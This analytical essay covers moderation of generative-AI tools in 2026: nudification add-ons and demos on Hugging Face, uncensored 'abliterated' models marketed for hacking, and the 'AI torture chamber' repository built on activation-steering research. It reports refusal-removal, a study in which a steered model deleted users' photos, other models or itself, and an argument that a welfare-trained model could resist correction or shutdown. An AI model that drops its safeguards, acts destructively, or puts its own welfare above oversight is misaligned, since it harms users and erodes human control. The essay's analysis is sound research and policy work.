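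Civitai enforced its ban on realistic depictions of minors more successfully. The researchers found no models designed to produce such depictions. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM.

Download counts don't measure harmful use, because someone may download a model and never run it, or may produce thousands of fake nudes with a single copy. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the hosts' data how much non-consensual intimate imagery people made.

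In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 models banned by Civitai that users had moved to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number the researchers had counted under the "Celebrity" tag seven months earlier. The counts don't cover exactly the same models, but they suggest that the ban pushed part of the collection to Hugging Face and that much of the rest had not reappeared there by then. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still online more than a week after 404 Media's article. Hugging Face later removed some of the tools that reporters had identified.

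### Hugging Face's current rules

Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025. The entry *Hugging Face Content Policy* in ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms records no change to the policy up to 21 October 2026.

The policy restricts sexual content "created without explicit consent" and "any sexual Content involving minors". The clause relevant to violent fiction covers content that "glorifies violence, suffering, or humiliation", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. The 2023 version also covered content that "promotes" these things. Removing that word helps novelists a little, because it is easier to show that a story does not glorify cruelty than that it does not promote it in any sense. But the 2023 clause referred to the suffering "of another", and without those words the rule more easily covers the suffering of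 an invented prisoner.

The technical clauses in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* restrict content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" to computer systems, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The first clause depends on a model's purpose. The second is harder to apply because a model generates no code until someone prompts it.

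Hugging Face has also changed its clause on proxies since 2023. It now lists proxies under abuse of its own services, so a moderator would have a weaker basis for removing a program that gets around the limits of another company's chatbot.

Another clause requires uploaders to minimise the risk that others could use their content to generate CSAM or "pro-terror material". ConductAtlas links this duty to users in Australia, where the online safety regulator, eSafety, has also warned the public about harmful models on the site in *Hugging Face*. The clause concerns what a model could do, whatever its maker intended, so anyone who has removed a model's refusals would find it hard to claim they had minimised that risk.

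Hugging Face may also moderate kinds of content that its policy does not list, in response to advances in machine learning. In a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, it promises to treat consent as "a core value" when it does so. This power is narrower than GitLab's power to enforce the "spirit" of its policy, because an author at least knows which value the moderators will apply. A user who disagrees with a decision can complain to Hugging Face or take the dispute to a certified outside body.

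### Tools for sexual images of politicians

In June 2026, the news publication Transformer found one Hugging Face user with more than a dozen add-ons for generating fake nudes of people in and around politics. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that the targets included members of Congress from both parties and a senior judge. The filenames showed that the add-ons were for a model used mainly to make pornography. None of the add-ons had an age restriction.

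These tools are easy to judge under any of the grounds Gorwa and Veale describe. Their filenames revealed their purpose, they depicted real people, and Hugging Face's policy already restricted sexual content made without consent. Hugging Face failed to enforce that policy, even though a moderator did not need to run the models or interpret a vague rule.

Transformer and 404 Media had reported hundreds of similar tools on Hugging Face a year earlier, and the company removed some of them. In 2026, most of the users Transformer had identified still seemed to have their accounts, though some or all of their files were gone. Hugging Face did not respond to the new report before publication.

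Transformer notes that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had explicitly banned distributing such tools, though the UK Parliament had passed a law that was not yet in force. The Take It Down Act did not cover the add-ons either.

### The audit of image-editing demos

A downloaded add-on takes some skill to use, but Spaces, the demos that visitors can run on Hugging Face's own pages, do not. The European research group AI Forensics examined Spaces in July 2026. Its report, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), states that it does not object to pornography as such and is concerned only with intimate images of real people who have not consented.

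In the first of the audit's three parts, the researchers selected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task and used a language model to review the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked their output, and none checked the prompts or pictures users submitted. The code review could miss safeguards built into the Spaces' models.

In the second part, the researchers addressed that gap by asking nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. They used one plain request and no jailbreak. Seven of the nine complied. The sample is small, but these were among the first tools a visitor would find.

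The researchers also published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and always returned an error message. In a week, they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages.

| Kind of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising a person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

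This record of requests is better evidence of what people want from a tool than a download count. However, an AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked only some of its answers. They also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual, but repeated requests may have inflated the figure. They removed duplicate submissions, but a user who got an error message might have reworded the request and tried again. To protect privacy, they recorded nothing that identified users, so they could not tell whether a small group had sent a large share of the requests. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that abuse of these tools is rare or unforeseeable.

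The audit prompted political action within days. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator. In the United States, Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face how many tools it had identified and removed, and how a victim could report one (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

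According to the letter, Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers used, but said that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. That may be true, since users write the code for Spaces and can process pictures in many ways. But AI Forensics found the problem with a much simpler method, giving nine models the same request, and Hugging Face could regularly run such a test on its most popular image editors. It could then require a filter or disable the demo.

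In June, the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" applications, which was due to take effect on 2 December 2026. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes the argument that such a ban misses the point because the tools need not be apps. But the ban may not be limited to apps. Bouchaud and Semenzin write that it covers both systems designed to make NCII and systems without reasonable safeguards against it. A general image editor with no filter could fall into the second group. It is less clear whether responsibility would lie with the author of a Space, the developer of the model or Hugging Face, which supplies the computers.

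### Uncensored models and the October removal

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The platform hosted about 2.9 million models that month, so roughly one in 450 had such a tag.

The count is only a rough guide. Uploaders choose the tags, so it misses uncensored models that nobody labelled. It may also count one model several times, because users often upload the same weights in different file formats. The count also doesn't show what people did with the models, since one that helps a novelist write and one that a criminal uses to produce malware could have the same tag.

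In early October, Hugging Face removed an uncensored model that its developer had marketed for offensive hacking. The developer's other uncensored models stayed online, including another version of the same original model. That version was available to anyone who accepted certain conditions, and the developer said it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

This difference makes sense if Hugging Face was judging models by their stated purpose. Its policy restricts content designed for unauthorised access, and as Stokel-Walker points out, a developer who removes safeguards has not necessarily designed a model for that purpose. But other developers' models also stayed online even though their pages advertised them for offensive hacking. The makers of one claimed to have tested it by producing ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. Hugging Face did not answer questions about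 why it had removed one such model and left others.

The most likely explanation is that somebody reported the first model, as seems to have happened with the voice models of Xi Jinping in 2023, but no published evidence confirms this. As with GitHub's unexplained bans, other developers have to guess the reason. Their easiest response is to choose a blander name, which does not make anyone safer.

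The concern about hacking has some experimental support. In September, Anthropic found that the open model from which the removed version was made produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. The first result measures capability and the second compliance. Neither shows how often criminals use such models or how many of them would fail without a ready-made version.

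### Nvidia's purchase

On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promises that the site will remain open to the whole AI industry and will support open models "from every model builder". This promise about who may publish on Hugging Face doesn't settle what they may publish.

Nvidia gains from a large and varied collection of models because people who download them need chips to run them. But it also has far more to lose than a start-up if customers or governments associate it with fake nudes of politicians. GitHub faced a related suspicion of serving its owner, Microsoft, in 2021, when it removed code for attacking one of Microsoft's products.

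The policy had not changed by late October. Seven weeks after the announcement, its text in ConductAtlas' archive was still the same, and the removal that month did not require a new rule.

### The dispute over uncensored models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". According to 何's (2026) Chinese-language report, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, Weidmann also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has an interest in that being true, and neither article gives figures to support it.

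These models do have practical uses, however. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that they help professionals investigate weaknesses, although he is worried about them. Writers want them for scenes such as the lighthouse keeper's threat to the smuggler, and GitHub's 2024 assurance about research did not clearly cover that use. A player who runs the game at home can't ask the model's developer for an exception.

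Woodward objects that although determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, offering the finished models to everyone spares people that effort. This probably saves little work for a skilled programmer with a small model, since free software automates the process. It saves more for someone without technical knowledge, or when the model is so large that modifying it requires expensive computers. A host that wanted to reduce abuse without excluding most writers could therefore start by restricting the most capable models.

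Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues that the possible benefits of uncensored models do not outweigh the risks and that a developer loses control of a model after releasing it. The spread of WizardLM 2 supports her point about control. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on the kind of harm. The audit of Spaces shows many people trying to undress somebody in a picture, and neither novelists nor researchers need a public tool for that. No comparable measurement shows that uncensored models for written fiction lead to harm outside the story.

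Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a middle way between models that their developers fully control and models with almost no limits. For fiction, this could mean a model that plays a cruel jailer convincingly but still refuses to write ransomware. Such a model would suit the lighthouse game and most horror stories, but it might not suit a thriller about hackers, because a model can't always tell a realistic scene from a request for working instructions.

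## The dispute over the "AI Torture Chamber" repository, autumn 2026

Many critics of the GitHub repository "ai-torture-chamber" wanted GitHub to remove the code because they believed that the program, running on somebody's own computer, might be making the model suffer. Critics of uncensored models and fake-nude tools worry instead about what people will do with the output.

### What the program did

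A user called terrafying published the repository. Koebler compares its "torture" and "pain" experiments to the *Saw* horror films and says terrafying ran them locally on several language models. The program changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so that the model writes about distress even if nothing in the prompt is distressing.

*The Only Thing Dumber Than Someone Creating an "AI Torture Chamber"* (Landymore, 2026) describes a website with a live feed of the results. One model's output described a "relentless, gnawing pain that grips me" and then became repetitive, with invented words such as "ununendling".

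A similar site called Research Chamber puts three models through four tests. Hawking (2026), in *'Torturing' LLMs Is Not Real*, describes one of them, "the *Saw* test", in which a model can press a button to stop its supposed pain but loses its last checkpoint, a saved version of itself. Hawking thought terrafying was apparently behind this site too, but it may belong to somebody else. The Stochastic Parrot's *The AI Torture Chamber* (2026) found that terrafying's own site attributes those three models to an independent replication, so some news reports may have treated two projects as one.

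The website The Stochastic Parrot is a weak source because an AI model writes its articles, but it is the only known source for some basic facts about the repository. It calls the project a hobbyist's reproduction of a research paper and reports that the README contains neither "torture" nor "chamber", although both words are in the repository's name.

### The Pain Axis

The research paper, *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), appeared on 12 September. It tested whether language models represent pain separately from fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. It defines pain functionally, as a state that its subject typically dislikes and tries to avoid or end, and that can disrupt normal behaviour. The definition includes grief and humiliation as well as physical pain, and it leaves open whether anyone feels the state.

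The researchers wrote 200 short sentences. Half described physical pain, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, or repeated failure. The other half were controls that resembled pain in one respect, such as sentences about fear or about harmless bodily sensations. They gave the sentences to 25 open models and recorded the activations, then did a subtraction:

pain direction = average activations for pain sentences − average activations for control sentences

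The result is a "direction", a consistent shift in the activations when a sentence involves pain. The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent among the control sentences.

They then measured how far each sentence lay along this direction. The main version of the direction scored between 0.93 and 1.00 at telling pain from the controls, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Scores were about the same in small models as in large ones. Sentences about an injury that doesn't hurt scored lower than pain but higher than the other controls, so the direction also responds slightly to injury.

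The researchers then used 420 short conversations to compare the effects of mistreating the model with those of the user's suffering. Conversations in which a user insulted, manipulated or repeatedly rejected the model scored 0.43 standard deviations above the average. Those in which the user was suffering scored 0.60 below it, and neutral conversations scored 0.35 below. Scores on the directions for fear and negative emotion rose more when the user was suffering than when the model was mistreated.

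This seems to be a distinction between "my pain" and "your pain", though the two sets of conversations also differed in content. To test whether content explained the difference, the researchers rewrote some of the insults so that users aimed them at themselves. The score fell in at least 22 of the 25 models, so the wording alone didn't cause the effect. It is unclear whether the direction represents the model's own pain or that of whoever is about to speak.

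### Adding the signal

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. Tagliabue and colleagues steered all 25 models while the models continued neutral sentences, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. At low strength, the models wrote about feeling trapped or confused. At higher strength, they called themselves worthless or failures, and at the highest strength most produced repetition or nonsense. The models hardly ever mentioned a body.

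The text Landymore quotes probably comes from near the top of this range. According to the paper, the broken words, which may seem like the most alarming part, are a sign that the signal has become too strong for the model to write normally.

Terrafying's signal also seems to have been much cruder. The Stochastic Parrot's *How Do You Torture an AI?* (2026) reports that the project used ten sentences, five first-person sentences about pain and five about mundane things. The site rebuilt the signal and found it very similar to signals for sadness (0.86, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated) and fear (0.82), and fairly similar even to pleasure (0.65). The signal may therefore have captured emotional first-person writing as much as pain.

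The paper makes this result plausible, because without good controls, a "pain" signal is largely a signal for unpleasantness. When Tagliabue and colleagues compared pain only with neutral sentences, the signal's overlap with fear rose from 0.12 to 0.58, and its overlap with negative emotion rose from 0.21 to 0.77.

### The change in the paper's conclusion

The news coverage in September and early October was about the paper's claim that models act to end their pain. Koebler gives the paper's original subtitle as "LLMs Represent Self-Directed Harm and Act to Relieve It". In the 31 October version, the subtitle ends with "Act on It".

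The original claim came from an experiment in which models chose between two buttons. One was described as relieving the model's pain but causing harm, such as deleting photos of the user's children, and the other did nothing. The researchers used three sizes of the model Qwen 2.5, which they had first trained to stop answering that an AI has no feelings. Without steering, the two larger models chose harmful relief in 0 to 4% of trials. With the pain signal, they chose it in 25 to 71%. A random signal of the same strength had a smaller effect.

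After the first press, the researchers removed the signal in some trials and secretly left it on in others. The two larger models pressed the harmful button again in 24 to 72% of trials when the signal was gone, and in 88 to 97% when it was still there. The researchers compared this behavior to patients asking for more medicine after receiving a placebo.

Further tests pointed to a different explanation. Steered models chose to delete the user's photos, another model or themselves in 51 to 94% of trials, even when pressing the button gave them nothing in return. When the researchers made the 32-billion-parameter model choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it picked the harmful one 94% of the time. Its accuracy on factual questions did not change, so the signal had not simply made it malfunction.

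The signal therefore seems to weaken a model's usual avoidance of harm. That would also explain the original result, because a model would stop deleting photos once it returned to normal. In a separate test, the researchers gave another model a tool that removed the signal, without describing what the tool did. The model used it on 2 to 5% of turns under the pain signal and on 7 to 9% under a random signal. Tagliabue and colleagues now write that the models "did not seek relief" and that they may have been unable to notice it.

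They also suggest that the signal might correspond to the despair of an animal that can't escape and stops trying. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because seeking relief and not seeking it would both count as signs of pain.

The revision makes the researchers more credible because they had reasons to prefer the more dramatic conclusion. Their project had funding from the Digital Sentience Consortium, and one of them has written a book on preventing AI suffering. But people who read the paper during the dispute may have seen a claim that is no longer in it.

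### A representation of pain and felt pain

A model needs to represent pain to write about it. If the keeper in the lighthouse game breaks a leg on the stairs, a model that could not tell pain from calm would continue the story badly. Finding such a representation doesn't show that the model feels pain, because a model can represent something without having its properties, as Claude did with the Golden Gate Bridge.

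Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that any model experiences the state, and they say it is unclear whether language models can be conscious at all. They also think steering may make a model play a character in pain. Their results don't settle whether the state would belong to the network, its usual assistant personality, a character in the conversation, or the next speaker.

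The behavioural results have further limits. The main button tests used one family of models after extra training, and the effects appeared only within a narrow range of signal strength. Most choices were close to normal at half the usual strength, and at 1.5 times the usual strength they depended on which button the researchers listed first.

### The call for removal

On 29 September, an X user called Danmar asked others to "mass report" the repository and called the models' testimony of pain "absolutely horrendous". Landymore quotes a further comment by Danmar: "Are there any legal avenues to pressure GitHub?" Danmar's call for reports has since disappeared from X. Other users posted screenshots of their own reports to GitHub, and many people mocked the campaign.

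The press covered the dispute within a day, and much of the coverage was hostile to the critics. Tom's Guide's *An AI ‘torture chamber’ went viral* describes a developer's parody in which a chatbot had constipation. Ferreira (2026), in *'AI Torture Chamber' triggers massive backlash for putting chatbots in simulated pain*, reports that some critics had issued death threats.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
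|---|---|
| 12 September | First version of *The Pain Axis* |
| 24 September | Terrafying creates the repository, according to The Stochastic Parrot |
| 29 September | Danmar calls for mass reports |
| 30 September | Koebler's article appears |
| 1 October | Tom's Guide covers the parody |
| 3 October | The Stochastic Parrot finds the repository public |
| 4 October | Ferreira reports death threats |
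| 8 October | Anthropic announces a rule against cruelty to its models |
| 31 October | Third version of *The Pain Axis*, with a weaker claim about relief |
| 12 November | Anthropic's rule takes effect |

### Whether GitHub removed the repository

News outlets disagreed about what happened to the repository. According to The Stochastic Parrot's comparison, Futurism and The News International reported that it had been taken down, while Yahoo Tech reported that it had remained available. Cybernews reported that it had been removed and that the developer had then restored it.

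The Stochastic Parrot also checked GitHub's record of the repository on 3 October. GitHub listed it as public and neither archived nor disabled. Someone had updated it at 17:31 UTC that day, so terrafying or another person with access could still work on it.

The record rules out a permanent removal before that date but not a temporary one. GitHub may have hidden the project and restored it after a review, or an automated filter may have hidden it in response to the reports. Terrafying may also have briefly made the repository private to escape the attention. A visitor can see the same "not found" page in each case, which could explain why journalists who checked at different times reached different conclusions.

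No known statement from GitHub or terrafying makes clear who acted, if anyone did, or why. GitHub may never have made a decision, so the case doesn't prove that it prohibits such projects or that it reviewed and approved this one.

### Mass reports and threats

Danmar could reasonably ask GitHub to look at the repository. Reporting a project is a normal part of moderation, as it was with DeepNude.

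A mass report adds very little to that request. If fifty people report the same file for the same reason, a moderator learns from the later reports only that many people are upset. That may justify reviewing the file sooner, but it doesn't change whether the file breaks a rule. People who respond to a call on X may not have read the code. They also have to choose a category of violation, so a repository that fits no category is likely to draw inaccurate reports.

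Many people believe that mass reports trigger suspensions, though this is unproven. If they are right, the campaign could still have worked without persuading anyone at GitHub. Because the tactic might work, organised groups have a reason to try it and their targets have a reason to fear them.

European law offers limited protection. The Digital Services Act requires larger platforms to suspend people who frequently submit clearly unfounded notices of illegal content. That rule would not cover a campaign in which hundreds of people each send one notice.

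The legal options Danmar asked about also look unpromising. Laws against cruelty protect people and animals, and none is known to protect a language model. A new American law against the text would face a serious constitutional problem. In United States v. Stevens (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on depictions of animal cruelty, even though the ban concerned real animals.

The death threats are the clearest case of potential harm to a real person in the dispute. Ferreira's report doesn't establish how many there were or how serious they were. GitHub prohibits threats of violence, but it can act only on those posted on its own service, such as in a project's discussions, while threats on X are a matter for X and the police. GitHub could also limit comments to past contributors if terrafying asked.

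### The argument from possible suffering

The critics' best argument doesn't require certainty that models suffer. Scientists disagree about what consciousness is, so no test can rule it out in a language model. The owner of such a program loses almost nothing by leaving it switched off. If models can suffer, the amount of suffering could be enormous, because anyone can copy a program and run it day and night.

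Some AI companies take the possibility seriously. Koebler quotes a 2025 post in which Anthropic asked whether people should be concerned about models' "potential consciousness and experiences". As precautions in their own study, Tagliabue and colleagues tried to use the weakest signal that had a measurable effect, avoided extreme scenarios and tracked their tests so as not to repeat them unnecessarily. A public feed of continuous distress does the opposite, so people who accept those precautions have a reason to object to it.

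The critics weakened their case by treating the output as testimony. A witness's statement is evidence because it reports something that happened to the witness and that the questioner did not script. The models produced words of distress because terrafying's program added a signal that makes them do so. The constipation parody illustrates the same problem, since a chatbot has no bowels and its complaints about them can't be accurate, however vivid.

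Better evidence of suffering would be behaviour that the signal doesn't directly produce, such as an effort to turn it off. The first version of the paper seemed to provide this, but the current one does not. The lack of such evidence makes suffering less likely but doesn't rule it out. The small size of the models that run on a home computer also makes it less likely, although nobody knows how large a model would have to be to feel anything.

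The argument is also hard to limit to one repository. In the paper, manipulation and repeated rejection by an ordinary user moved models along the same direction. If that movement is reason enough for concern, the insults people type into commercial chatbots every day matter far more than terrafying's experiments. Koebler sees a related inconsistency in some people who worry about models' welfare but also build them to do work that humans find tedious.

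### The argument from character

Hawking is certain that the models feel nothing but still thinks the project reflects badly on people who enjoy it. He argues that "harmless behavior can still be revealing" and compares the developer to a stranger at a party who proudly admits to always siding with the slavers in a video game.

A stronger version of this claim holds that the behaviour changes people as well as revealing something about them. Immanuel Kant argued that cruelty to animals hardens a person towards other people, and the same argument could apply to cruelty to a machine that begs convincingly. Hawking suggests that the habit might carry over because, until recently, people had met fluent language only from thinking beings, so they respond to a chatbot as though it were one.

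Neither version gives GitHub much reason to act. The stronger one needs evidence that people who run such programs treat others worse, and the coverage includes none. The Supreme Court found similar evidence about violent video games unconvincing in 2011. The weaker version would require moderators to judge a developer's personality from a repository. They could easily be wrong, since the same code might come from a sadist, a curious student or someone who worries about AI suffering and wants others to see it.

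### The argument that it is horror fiction

Koebler calls the project a "glorified text adventure game". Hawking says the Research Chamber site draws on whatever bad torture fiction was in the models' training data, and describes the result as "second-rate torture porn". On this view, the victims are characters, and GitHub should treat the output like any other horror story.

The comparison is slightly too simple because the methods differ. A horror game uses written instructions to make the model play a prisoner, while Terrafying's program can change what the model writes without giving it a role. Someone who thinks models might have inner states could reasonably find Terrafying's method more troubling.

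But the difference in results may be small. The Stochastic Parrot says it could not distinguish the steered text from role-play. In its reconstruction, one sentence that appealed to authority shifted a model's choice about a stop button nearly twice as far as the pain signal did. The site's measurements are tentative until somebody else repeats them, but they agree with the paper's warning that steering may simply produce a character in pain.

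The fiction view also explains why the text disturbs people who don't believe anything is suffering. Hawking admits finding it unpleasant to read, as many people find graphic novels about torture. Such disgust is a good reason for a warning, but it isn't evidence of a victim.

### The repository under GitHub's rules

GitHub's rule on AI tools bans projects that further child sexual abuse material, violent extremist content or non-consensual intimate imagery. None of the reports describes anything of the kind in terrafying's project.

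The remaining rules, on violent content, cover material that gratuitously depicts or glorifies violence. The code is a procedure for changing numbers and contains nothing gruesome. The rules apply to content posted on GitHub, which would include saved conversations in the repository and any results page that terrafying published through GitHub Pages, but not text on an unrelated website.

Even the output fits the rule poorly. In the paper, steered models wrote about worthlessness and failure and rarely mentioned a body. A narrator's account of feeling forgotten and ashamed is bleak, but it doesn't depict violence any more than a poem about depression does. The surrounding scenarios, such as a stop button that destroys part of the model, are closer to violence, but GitHub's defence for creative works would still be available for them.

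The critics' best textual argument may rest on the word "glorifies". The name "ai-torture-chamber" advertises torture as an attraction, and GitHub considers how a developer markets a project when it applies the AI tools rule. But dark titles are normal in horror, and if the README really avoids the word "torture" and presents the project as an experiment, the name alone would be weak evidence.

The critics complained that running the program hurts someone. GitHub's detailed violence page refers to harm against "human beings or animals", so to act on that complaint, GitHub would have to read "animals" very loosely or rewrite the page. It would first have to decide that a model can be a victim, which philosophers and AI companies disagree about. GitHub's moderators have no special competence to settle that question, and its reporting forms are poorly suited to resolving it.

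Even if GitHub added models to the list, the harm would occur on private computers whenever somebody ran the program. Removing the repository might reduce the number of people who try it, but it would not stop terrafying or anyone who already had a copy.

A rule against causing pain signals would also affect the research. Tagliabue and colleagues keep their code and data on GitHub, where they link to three independent analyses. *I gave LLMs emotional damage* describes a playful program that lets visitors steer a chatbot with six emotions, including fear and sadness. GitHub would need to distinguish these projects from terrafying's by purpose, as it does with malware. The Stochastic Parrot found a weakness in terrafying's project as research, because a script ran each test five times with settings that always gave the same answer, so four of the runs added no information. But amateur research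 is often flawed, and GitHub's dual-use rule does not require research to be done well.

On the known facts, GitHub had no clear grounds to disable the repository. If it contained long passages of distress, moderators could have asked terrafying to add a warning, which would have been a proportionate response.

Another host might decide differently. Hugging Face's clause on glorifying suffering doesn't specify whose suffering counts, so a moderator there could apply it to a model's simulated despair without deciding whether the model felt it. GitLab could rely on the "spirit" of its policy, which would leave terrafying even less to dispute.

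### Anthropic's rule on cruelty

Nine days after the call for mass reports, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, so it adopted the rule as a precaution.

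The timing suggests a connection with the dispute, but nothing published shows one. The rule would not have applied to terrafying, because it covers only people who use Anthropic's models. Anthropic runs those models on computers it controls and doesn't release their weights, so a customer can type abuse at Claude but can't add a pain signal to its activations.

As a model provider, Anthropic produces each reply and can check what a customer has written over a long period. When it ends an abusive conversation or closes an account, the conduct on its service stops. GitHub, by contrast, stores a program that somebody else may run on another company's model, and it never sees when or how they run it. To moderate such a project, GitHub would have to predict from the code whether people would use it for cruelty.

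The exemptions also show how narrow a workable rule has to be. A customer could ask Claude to play the jailer's prisoner in a horror story, since that is a dark creative theme, and a researcher could study how Claude responds to insults. The rule would cover only prolonged abuse with no purpose, which a moderator can recognise only by reading the conversation. GitHub could not do that unless a developer had saved the conversation in the repository.

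Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, says that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026), he also called protecting models' welfare "very dangerous", arguing that a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control.

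The second objection deserves attention even from people who reject the first, because a model that puts its own welfare above its instructions could resist being corrected or switched off. But it concerns what developers teach a model, and a rule in a customer agreement doesn't have to be part of that training. It applies more directly to the document Anthropic uses to train Claude, in which the company also discusses consciousness, as Koebler notes.

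Microsoft owns GitHub, so Suleyman's opinion could matter if GitHub ever considered a rule to protect models, but there is no sign that it influenced how GitHub treated terrafying's repository. His concern about control is also a reason to keep such research online. Tagliabue and colleagues found that a single added signal could make a normally harmless model delete a user's photos, and people who want to keep AI under control need to understand that result whether or not the model felt anything.
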